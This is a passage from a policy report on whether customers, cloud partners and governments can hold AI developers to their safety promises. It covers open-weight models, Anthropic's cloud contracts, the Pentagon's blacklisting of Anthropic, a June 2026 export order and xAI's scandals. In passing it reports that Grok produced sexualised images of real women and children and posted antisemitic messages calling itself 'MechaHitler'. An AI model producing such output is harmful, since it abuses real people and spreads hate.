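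Supporters of open weights answer that buyers shouldn't have to rely so much on developers' promises. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists auditability, data privacy and control among the reasons people adopt open models. CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 shows the benefit of auditability, since it downloaded and tested the model without needing Z.ai to grant access, and anyone with enough computing power could do the same. With a closed model, outsiders can test only what the developer lets them access, and the developer may change the model afterwards.

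Inspecting a model's weights still doesn't show how its developer behaves, such as whether it skipped a safety test or how it guards its unreleased models. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included all the training data information that the standard definition of open source AI requires.

The other argument for open weights is that they strengthen competition and help customers avoid lock-in. A coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations made this argument in July 2026, according to Xu and colleagues. At first sight, the market for open models doesn't look competitive. Kimi receives 61% of US companies' spending on open models, DeepSeek 15%, GLM 11%, Meta's Llama 7% and Alibaba's Qwen 3%. These shares give a concentration index of at least 4,125, slightly above the 4,067 for enterprise API spending as a whole.

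But this concentration gives Moonshot much less power than Anthropic or OpenAI has. If Moonshot raises the price of its own service, other companies can host the same model for less, provided the licence allows it. A buyer that has already downloaded the model doesn't need Moonshot until it wants a newer one. Open-weight models are therefore a strong answer to worries about lock-in, since even a very dominant closed developer would lose many customers if it treated them badly enough. They do much less to protect people outside the market, whom an attacker could harm with either an open or a closed model.

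Forcing developers to be more open could also hurt buyers. In Xu and colleagues' economic model, a full-openness rule can make a rival's AI model so easy to adopt that a low early fee no longer helps a developer keep its customer. The developer then raises its fee to earn what it can before the customer leaves. Customers may then spend less on adapting the model, and the loss can outweigh the gain from easier switching.

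### How US policy could narrow the option

Chinese models account for 89% of American companies' spending on open models, so buyers' threat to switch to open models depends heavily on US policy towards China. Constantin reports that the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips. Another dispute concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on hacking. If US measures cut Chinese developers off from chips or from American models' answers, their next models would probably arrive later, and the four-month gap would grow.

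US policymakers have also debated banning open weights and decided against it, according to Mozilla. The possibility of restrictions still weakens customers' threat to switch to open-weight models, because a company may hesitate to rebuild its software around a model if it might not be allowed to use the model's successors.

Existing copies would keep working whatever happens to the supply of new ones. Western models would also remain, and Ergo makes the threat less dependent on China than it was in November. But Western developers can stop publishing weights. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025, then launched Muse Spark without them in April 2026, though Amazon's comparison now includes a version called Muse Spark Open. A buyer that switches to an open model because it distrusts one developer's promises still depends on another developer continuing to publish.

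## Cloud partners and developers that depend on each other

Cloud partners could probably hurt a developer more than any ordinary customer could. They supply the computers that run its models, bring in a large part of its sales and know things about it that customers never learn. But they have also invested billions of dollars in developers and expect to earn far more by renting them computers, so hurting a developer would usually hurt them too.

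### What partners know

Much of what outsiders know about these relationships comes from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The FTC ordered five companies to provide internal documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and about Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The companies' answers cover the period up to September 2024. The staff removed many names, so it is often unclear which partnership a finding is about.

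At least one cloud company could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue. More than one had access to core technology behind the developer's models, sometimes with the right to test it. In at least one partnership, engineers from one company could spend most of their time working with the other. An engineer in that position might well notice if the developer skipped a safety test, whereas a bank that only uses the model would not.

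Partners can also raise concerns early. The FTC found at least one partnership in which the cloud company's executives could advise the developer, and at least one in which the cloud company got advance notice of important decisions. When Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, a spokesperson said that Microsoft would still receive information and that regular meetings would help the companies work together on safety and security.

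One developer effectively couldn't release a new model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. This gives the partner a natural moment to ask about safety. A partner that took a long time to check a model might delay the developer's own launch, though a developer presumably wouldn't sign a contract that allowed a long delay.

The cloud companies mostly wanted information for commercial reasons, such as planning data centres and learning how to build their own models. A company can read its partner's revenue figures every week without asking whether the partner is keeping its safety promises. But a cloud company that wanted to know could find out much more easily than a customer could.

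### How much Anthropic and its partners have at stake

In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's sales, or about $2.16 billion, came through Amazon's and Google's clouds, up from 11% in 2023. The figures come from 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese news report on a draft prospectus that Reuters obtained. Anthropic paid the two companies about $351 million on these sales, or 16 cents per dollar.

Cloud platforms accounted for 48% of Anthropic's sales during part of 2026, but press reports disagree about which part. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) gives January to September, while *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the first half. The first half is more likely because, as Mowshowitz points out, the October prospectus didn't include full third-quarter results. If so, about $7.8 billion of sales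 went through the cloud platforms in six months.

A cloud company could reduce its sales of Anthropic's models without dropping them. It could tell its sales staff to recommend another model, or give Anthropic less computing power when there isn't enough for everyone. Anthropic reportedly warns in its draft prospectus that cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, which might influence how they allocate computing power and promote its models.

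Far more money is due to go from Anthropic to its partners. Kahn reports that $389.9 billion of Anthropic's commitments is with Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, the AI business of SpaceX, which makes Grok. But that total mixes two kinds of commitment. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, explains that the Amazon, Google and Microsoft figures are minimums, which Anthropic owes even if it uses less, whereas the $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI is a maximum. Anthropic amended its filing on 2 November and raised the Google minimum from about $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The contracts now look like this:

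| Supplier | Commitment | Runs until | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Mid-2033 | As above, and for any capacity Microsoft doesn't deliver |
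| SpaceXAI | At most $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 (SpaceXAI can do the same) |

The three minimums add up to $276.2 billion. Sean puts Anthropic's total computing and infrastructure commitments at $895.4 billion, which includes other suppliers and contracts that Anthropic may be able to cancel in part.

Amazon and Google also own large parts of Anthropic. After Anthropic sells shares to the public, Amazon is expected to hold 14.7% and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Most of these shares carry no votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), strategic business partners are the main holders of its Class N shares, which have no votes except where the law requires them. Seven co-founders control 50.1% of the ordinary vote, and an independent trust can choose a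 majority of the board. So Amazon can't use its shares to vote out directors who broke a safety promise. It could sell its shares, which would generally become voting shares if the buyer were unconnected to it, but it would have to accept whatever price investors would pay after the breach.

Google has promised Anthropic up to $20 billion more, partly depending on Anthropic's revenue, and Amazon has promised up to $15 billion more as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, notes that Anthropic blacked out the targets and large parts of its other commercial agreements. The conditions we know about reward growth. They could punish a broken safety promise indirectly, because Google can defer some of its money if Anthropic loses enough customers to miss a revenue target. But they could also make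 a developer less willing to delay a model for safety reasons, since a delay may cost it revenue too.

Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, has a harsher condition. It will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of rent, normally at 9% interest but at 13% on any debt issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Partners can evidently write financial penalties for breach into their contracts when their own money is at risk.

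### Microsoft's weaker hold on OpenAI

Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019 and owns 27% of it, according to Quartz (2026). In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive* reports that Microsoft also secured access to OpenAI's models until 2032, "with safety guardrails". That access includes models built after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work people do. The guardrails are the closest thing to a safety term in the public accounts of the deal, but it isn't clear who has to apply them or what happens if they aren't applied.

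In April 2026 the two companies loosened their relationship. OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* sets out the main changes:

- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud.
- Its products still launch first on Azure, unless Microsoft can't support what they need and chooses not to.
- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but other companies can now have one too.
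- Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue.

OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.

Under the old terms, Microsoft was the only large cloud company that could sell OpenAI's models. If it had refused to sell one because it didn't trust OpenAI's safety tests, OpenAI couldn't have turned to another large cloud company. Now OpenAI could offer the same model through Amazon. OpenAI wanted this change for commercial reasons. Its head of revenue complained in a memo that the original terms had made it harder to reach business customers, according to a CNBC report cited by Quartz.

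Amazon had already become an important partner of OpenAI by then. In February 2026 it committed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, which planned to add $100 billion to its existing $38 billion contract for Amazon's cloud. Oracle's contract is even bigger, at about $300 billion, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which puts OpenAI's total commitments at $730.4 billion. These figures are less reliable than Anthropic's because OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, and the cancellation terms of most of its contracts aren't publicly known.

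### Who would lose more if they separated

A partner's bargaining power depends on its outside option, the best thing it could do if the relationship ended. Suppose a partnership is worth $10 billion a year each to a cloud company and a developer. Without it, the cloud company could earn $8 billion by renting its computers to others, while the developer could earn only $3 billion using computers from another provider. Separating would cost the cloud company $2 billion a year and the developer $7 billion, so the cloud company could demand a lot, including better safety practices. If their outside options were swapped, the developer could mostly ignore the cloud company's demands.

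In 2024, the cloud companies had fairly good alternatives if their partnerships with AI developers failed. One wrote in a document the FTC obtained that if its partner ran out of money, it could rent the computers to others or use them itself. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". Microsoft still has a licence to OpenAI's technology, which would be worth a lot if the two companies fell out.

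The contracts have grown much larger since then. Sean calculates that Anthropic's $110 billion minimum is about 19% of everything Amazon's cloud customers have ordered but not yet received. Amazon might struggle to find new customers for that much capacity, especially if it had designed the computers around Anthropic's needs. The FTC similarly says that other developers might find it hard to adapt their models to a supercomputer that Microsoft built for OpenAI.

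Moving between clouds is slow for developers as well. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its work to Azure, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. Software for one company's AI chips often won't run on another's. Anthropic has already done some of the work of adapting, because it uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. It also had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, but it can't buy computing power quickly when every data centre is full.

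A cloud company that stopped supplying Anthropic with computing power over a broken safety promise could also lose its right to Anthropic's payments. Anthropic can leave each of the three big contracts if the supplier commits a serious breach, and withholding computing power would probably count as one. Amazon could then lose much of its $110 billion. This would be different if a contract let the supplier suspend service after a broken safety promise, but the published summaries mention no such right.

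SpaceXAI, a direct competitor with a failing grade in the AI Safety Index, may be able to hurt Anthropic faster than any other supplier. Zinner reports that Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month, or roughly $37 billion a year, once all the capacity is running. The minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft together average about $34 billion a year. From early 2027, SpaceXAI can cancel on 90 days' notice without showing that Anthropic did anything wrong, and it could use the computers to build its own models. It could therefore cancel to get ahead in the market even if Anthropic kept its safety promises.

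### Why punishing a developer costs a partner so much

A cloud partner can be an AI developer's supplier, reseller, investor and rival at the same time, so punishing the developer affects the partner in all four roles.

Suppose a developer worth $400 billion quietly drops a safeguard. A cloud company that owns 15% of it considers suspending the partnership for a year. Here is what that might do to the cloud company, with invented numbers:

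| Role | What changes | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | It loses $4 billion of profit on computing but makes $3 billion by renting the computers to others | −$1 billion |
| Reseller | It loses $1 billion in sales fees but earns half of that on other developers' models | −$0.5 billion |
| Investor | The developer's value falls by 10%, or $40 billion, and the cloud company owns 15% of that | −$6 billion |
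| Rival | Some customers move to the cloud company's own model | +$1 billion |
| **Total** | | **−$6.5 billion** |

Punishing the developer would cost the cloud company $6.5 billion, compared with $0.5 billion if it didn't own the shares. The developer would fear losing $40 billion, but it can work out these costs too, so it won't expect the cloud company to carry out the threat unless the breach puts more than $6.5 billion of the cloud company's own money at risk.

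Amazon's stake in Anthropic is even larger. McEachran reported that Anthropic was expected to be worth $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. At the lower figure, Amazon's 14.7% would be worth about $220 billion. A 5% fall in Anthropic's value would then cost Amazon about $11 billion, as much as Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon in an average year.

Owning shares in the developer does give a partner a reason to prevent a breach. If dropping the safeguard adds a 5% chance of an accident that ruins the developer, the cloud company in the example has an expected loss of $3 billion on its $60 billion of shares, so it should object strongly beforehand. After the breach, it can still press the developer to restore the safeguard, but punishing the developer as a warning to others would further reduce the value of those shares. The developer may therefore expect a partner to complain before a breach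 and help limit the damage afterwards.

Threats of smaller punishments are more credible. A cloud company could stop promoting the developer's newest model for a month, which would cost it little and hardly affect its shares. It could also delay the model's launch on its cloud until the developer answered its questions. If the developer cares about being first to market, even a two-week delay could hurt.

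A partner that owns shares in two competing developers risks less by punishing one of them. Amazon sells computing power to both Anthropic and OpenAI and has agreed to invest in both. Microsoft also owns shares in both. If Amazon stopped promoting Claude and some customers chose OpenAI's models on its cloud instead, Amazon would earn back part of what it lost.

### Why several clouds weaken each one's threat

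A developer that sells through one cloud has good reason to fear losing it. Suppose customers buy $30 billion of a developer's models each year through one cloud company. If that company stops selling them, 40% of the customers buy directly from the developer, and the rest pick another model on the same cloud. The developer loses $18 billion of sales a year.

Now suppose three clouds sell $10 billion each and one of them drops the developer. Customers can get the same model from two other clouds or directly, so perhaps 80% of them keep it. The developer loses only $2 billion. The cloud company that dropped it does worse than before, because it loses 80% of those sales to others instead of 40%. (Customers who have all their data on one cloud may find it hard to move, which would make the difference smaller.)

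The three clouds could still take away $18 billion by acting together, but each would rather let the other two bear the cost. Competitors that agree to boycott a supplier may also break competition law, even if they have a good reason. A public report on a developer's safety record would avoid part of this problem, because each cloud could respond to it separately.

Developers work with several cloud companies mainly to get more computing power and more customers. This also leaves Anthropic, which sells through three large clouds, with less to fear from any one of them, and OpenAI has had less to fear from Microsoft since April. Competition among the clouds therefore makes it easier for a developer to break a safety promise without being punished by its partners.

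Mutual dependence can also protect a careful developer. A partner with all the power might demand an earlier launch because it has data centres to fill and revenue to report. Anthropic would have found it harder to delay its next model by six weeks if a single cloud company supplied all its computers and badly wanted the new model.

### What happened when Grok made sexualised images

In January 2026, users of the social network X were using Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and, in some cases, children. The evidence was public, and almost everyone agreed that this was wrong. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until the problem was fixed. Neither company did so while the scandal was at its height. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and X restricted the image tool within weeks.

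App stores are a good test of whether partners are willing to punish developers, because they have much less to lose than a cloud company that owns part of a developer. Apple could have removed Grok without losing a large cloud contract, but removing X as well would have angered many users and started a political fight with its owner, Elon Musk. The companies may have decided that they could safely leave the matter to governments, which were already acting. This is a bad sign for less visible breaches, such as a skipped safety test, because nobody outside would be asking partners to act.

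Apple or Google may have privately threatened to remove the apps unless X restricted the tool. From outside, this would have looked much the same as waiting. We also can't tell how much the app stores influenced X's decision compared with governments, advertisers and bad publicity.

Microsoft also had to make a choice, because it had been selling Grok models through Azure since 2025. A cloud company in that position can put its own filters around a model, which is a milder response than dropping it. The FTC quotes Microsoft advertising "responsible AI content filtering" as a benefit of buying OpenAI's models through Azure. Filters protect the cloud company's customers and reputation while letting it keep its sales. But they also spare the developer much of the punishment, because it still earns money from the model while someone else provides the safeguards.

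Microsoft restricted its staff's use of Anthropic's models during the dispute over Claude Fable 5, but it did so to protect its own secrets, not to object to a missing safeguard.

### Whether partners act in private

People who trust cloud partners to discipline developers could reasonably reply that a partner seldom needs to punish a developer in public, because it can call the chief executive instead. A few partners account for much of a developer's business, and Hirschman expected voice to work best under those conditions. If private pressure works, outsiders will find no cancelled contracts or delisted models.

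Cloud partners also risk their own reputations when a model fails. Microsoft uses OpenAI's models in its office software, and the FTC cites reports that Amazon turned to Claude for its Alexa voice assistant. If Alexa gave a child dangerous advice, most parents would blame Amazon, even if another company had trained the model. A cloud company that sells to banks and hospitals also has a reputation for security that took many years to build. Amazon and Microsoft therefore have good reasons to test a model themselves and to insist that the developer fix any problems they find.

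The argument is strongest for faults that would appear in the partner's own products. It is weaker for promises about how a developer guards its unreleased models or tests whether they could help someone make biological weapons, because few Alexa users would ever learn of a breach unless it led to a disaster. A partner that owns a seventh of the developer should still worry about a disaster, but its losses, like the developer's, are limited to what it has at stake.

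Private pressure also does little to help anyone else punish the developer. A partner that discovers a skipped test may get the developer to run it, which is a real improvement. But the partner has strong reasons to keep quiet. The news would reduce the value of its shares and alarm its cloud customers, and it has probably promised to keep the developer's information confidential. Customers would then go on trusting the developer without knowing about the skipped test. Other developers wouldn't learn that breaking a safety promise has consequences, and the developer itself would learn only that it had to satisfy its partner.

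Outsiders can't easily establish whether partners press developers over safety. The FTC was able to find out about partners' influence because it could order companies to produce documents, but its study was about competition. We would learn much more from a similar study of how often partners had questioned a developer's safety tests, and what happened next, than from counting the models that cloud providers have dropped.

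## Whether governments can punish developers they rely on

A government has more ways to punish a developer than a cloud partner does. It can fine the developer, investigate it, stop buying from it or forbid it to sell a model abroad, and it normally owns no shares in the developer that would lose value. But the US government might be very lenient with a leading developer, because it uses frontier models in its own work, including in war, and its leaders want American developers to stay ahead of Chinese ones. In 2026 it was still quite willing to punish one, though its longest-lasting penalty was for the developer's refusal to drop a safety restriction.

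### Why a government might shield a developer

A government has a reason to be lenient with a national champion, a company it treats as vital to the country's economic or military standing. If AI is a race with China, for example, anything that slows an American developer helps China. If officials also use the developer's models every day, punishing it could disrupt their own work. A developer that knows this has less to fear from breaking a safety promise.

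American officials have often talked about AI in this way. An executive order of January 2025 made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the White House called its AI plan that July *Winning the Race*. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Similarly, prosecutors may have spared the auditor KPMG in 2005 because only four large auditors were left.

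Critics of the Pentagon's decision to blacklist Anthropic in early 2026 made the same argument, but the government went ahead. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, quote the Democratic senator Kirsten Gillibrand calling the decision "a gift to our adversaries". Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist of the FTC, said it would hurt American AI companies and make it harder for the military to buy the best technology.

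### The restriction that Anthropic kept

Anthropic agreed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in July 2025. The military used Claude to analyse intelligence through Maven, a system built by the software company Palantir. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

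In January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. By mid-February the Pentagon was pressing four developers to accept this wording. Anthropic had not agreed after months of talks, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

The two sides also disagreed about what an Anthropic executive had meant by a question. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, the executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, took the question as a sign that Anthropic might make its software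 stop working. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for companies from hostile countries. He also announced that nobody who did business with the military could do business with Anthropic.

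The two bans were terms of use, not part of Anthropic's safety framework, but they were public promises meant to prevent serious harm. Dropping them under pressure would have been a breach much like the others considered here, and it would have saved the contract. In the developer's condition from the section on dominant developers, the saving from a breach is usually the money not spent on a safeguard. Here, the saving would have been all the losses that came from angering the government.

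Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks. According to Scientific American, it first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then hurriedly added limits on surveillance after protests from the public and its own staff. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". So public pressure did lead OpenAI to change the deal, but the company kept the business.

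### What the blacklisting cost Anthropic

Bloomberg's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* (2026) found that the Pentagon had paid Anthropic only $2 million in 2025. At February's sales rate of $14 billion a year, Anthropic took in that much in about an hour and a quarter, and would have taken in the full $200 million in a little over five days. If the government had only moved its own business elsewhere, Anthropic would have lost very little revenue.

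Hegseth's order to contractors was far more dangerous to Anthropic because so many large companies sell to the military. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, told Bloomberg that enforcing it would be "a death blow", since it would cut Anthropic off from partners such as Amazon. But Bullock and other lawyers thought the law covered only the work that contractors did for the Pentagon. The formal notice, which arrived on 4 March, seemed similarly limited. Amodei said it applied only where customers used Claude as a direct part of a military contract.

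Most companies read it the same way. Microsoft said its lawyers had studied the rule and that it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence, and Amazon and Google took much the same position. Companies that depended on military contracts were more cautious. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that ten start-ups backed by the investor J2 Ventures stopped using Claude for defence work and began replacing it. The arms maker Lockheed Martin also said it would look to other suppliers, and that it expected little disruption because no part of its work depended on a single AI company.

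Consumers, by contrast, moved toward Anthropic. More than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the week after the blacklisting, by Anthropic's count, and it became the most popular AI app on Apple's app store in more than 20 countries. Ramp's figures don't show much damage among US businesses either, since the share paying Anthropic rose sharply between January and April. Anthropic's popularity with programmers probably explains most of that rise, and a free sign-up is worth little by itself. But the sign-ups are the best evidence so far of customers rewarding a developer for keeping a promise, in this case one that protected people other than the customers.

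Anthropic told the courts that the label had cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had good reason to estimate its losses high, because it was suing over them. Still, some of the damage may be hard to see from outside, because a company that wants a military contract next year might quietly avoid Claude now.

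### What the courts decided

Hegseth had used two laws to blacklist Anthropic, so the company had to challenge the decision in two courts. One law protects defence procurement. The other, from 2018, covers supply chain security in federal purchasing more broadly. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges to decisions made under the 2018 law.

| | Defence procurement law | 2018 supply chain law |
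|---|---|---|
| Court | District court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Spring 2026 | Blocked the designation in March | Refused in April to suspend it |
| Main ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1 (25 September) |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

The March injunction left the Pentagon free to buy from whomever it liked, as Semafor pointed out. The courts were deciding whether the Pentagon could label Anthropic a danger and make other companies avoid it.

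In August, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its views. She struck down the designation under the procurement law, Trump's ban on federal use and Hegseth's order to contractors. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* quotes her observation that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which it would hardly have done if it feared sabotage. She also cited the government's use of Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence that its concerns weren't sincere. The government's reliance on Anthropic therefore undermined its claim that the company was dangerous.

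The Pentagon continued to act under the other law. On 3 September, Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", a day after the commerce secretary said the administration trusted the company.

The D.C. Circuit then sided with the Pentagon. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it stops working, and two of the three judges held that motives don't matter. Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old version forever. On that reading, any developer that updates its models could be a supply chain risk, including a developer that strengthens a safeguard.

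The judges also disagreed with Lin about why the Pentagon had punished Anthropic, though they were reviewing a different designation. They accepted that the law protects Anthropic's right to campaign for AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a supplier that openly enforces its own restrictions. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, other developers will have noticed, and promising to restrict military use is now riskier for them.

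By 20 November the full court hadn't said whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lawyers have told military contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The law may not require that, but a nervous contractor could find it simpler than proving that nobody has used Claude on a military project.

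### How long the Pentagon took to leave

The Pentagon kept using Claude after declaring Anthropic a risk, and Trump's order gave it six months to stop. *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) cites a CBS News report that the military used Claude in the war on Iran, which began the day after the ban. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from Anthropic's tools (*Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, Bloomberg, 2026).

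On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By early October, about seven months after the order, the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

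Most executives in Zapier's survey thought they could change AI supplier within four weeks. The Pentagon needed seven months, even though it badly wanted to leave its supplier and had a direct order from the president and a very large budget. Most businesses could probably move faster, because they don't face the security checks required on classified networks and aren't fighting a war. But a buyer that has built one model into its most important work is locked in for a while, even if it is a government.

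Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on one model. He said Maven users preferred ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that replacing Claude had not affected operations (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reasons to play down any problems, but a serious failure would have been hard to hide for long.

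The Pentagon now buys from several developers, which makes it easier to drop any one of them. In February, punishing Anthropic meant removing the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. If the Pentagon falls out with OpenAI next year, it can give the work to Google or xAI, whose models it already uses. This weakens the national champion argument for the next developer it falls out with.

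### The June export order

The government acted against Anthropic again on 12 June 2026, much faster than before. Days after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using them. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company turned the models off for everyone.

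Accounts of that day differ. An Anthropic source told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without explaining the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the newest model. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

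The reported reasons had more to do with safety than the February dispute did. Officials worried about the models' hacking abilities, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). They also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Competition with China is usually a reason to leave developers alone, but a powerful American model gives the US no advantage if China can use it too.

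Nolan also reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the people who warned officials about the models. Amazon is Anthropic's cloud supplier and a shareholder, so it had strong reasons to keep any worries private. If the reports are right, Anthropic lost its newest models within days of a partner's warning to the government. We don't know whether Jassy wanted that result, but a developer can't be sure that a partner with billions at stake will keep quiet.

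On 26 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, decided that "appropriate safeguards" were in place and let some organisations use Mythos again (Zimmermann, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*, 2026). By early July the government had lifted the controls on both models. Security and technology companies had complained about losing tools they used or hoped to use (Bloomberg, *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026), which may have helped to shorten the ban. Such complaints give a useful developer some protection, at least against a sanction that takes its product away from everyone.

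No one seems to have accused Anthropic of breaking a published promise in this case. Kahn (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos are back* that the government set no transparent rules for future releases. So the order showed other developers that the government could stop a model in a day, but not how to avoid a similar order.

### How governments treated xAI

xAI has one of the worst safety records of any frontier developer, and the US government bought from it during both of its biggest scandals. In July 2025, its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". Within a week, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same maximum as for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Officials had probably negotiated it before the scandal, but they didn't delay it.

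Civilian officials reacted differently at first. That August, Wired reported that the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, had dropped a planned deal with xAI after the antisemitic posts. Later that month, Wired reported that a GSA official had emailed staff, telling them to put Grok back on the list of approved products, on instructions from the White House. In September 2025, GSA announced that agencies could buy Grok for 42 cents. If these reports are accurate, an agency punished xAI for about two months until someone more senior stopped it.

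The scandal over sexualised images in January 2026 deterred the Pentagon even less. xAI's own rules banned pornographic images of real people, so this was close to a broken promise. On 12 January, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into X. The same day, Hegseth announced that Grok would join the Pentagon's internal AI platform. By late summer, Grok was available on that platform and to Maven users.

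The European Commission opened its own investigation into Grok on 26 January, and Britain's data protection regulator followed in February. These regulators can impose penalties that a large company would notice. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide yearly turnover under the EU's Digital Services Act, and Ofcom can fine it up to 10% under Britain's Online Safety Act. Opening a case forces the company to answer questions, though it isn't a punishment.

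European governments had less to lose by punishing xAI, because their armies don't rely on Grok and xAI isn't their national champion. But they had to consider how the US government would react. When the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for unrelated failings, the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called it an attack on the American people. A national champion's home government can therefore shield it abroad by imposing consequences on other governments that punish it.

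### The consumer protection investigation

The US government's most direct way to punish a broken safety promise is probably through the FTC, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that advertises a safeguard it has stopped using might well be deceiving its customers, and the FTC would not need a new AI law to act against it.

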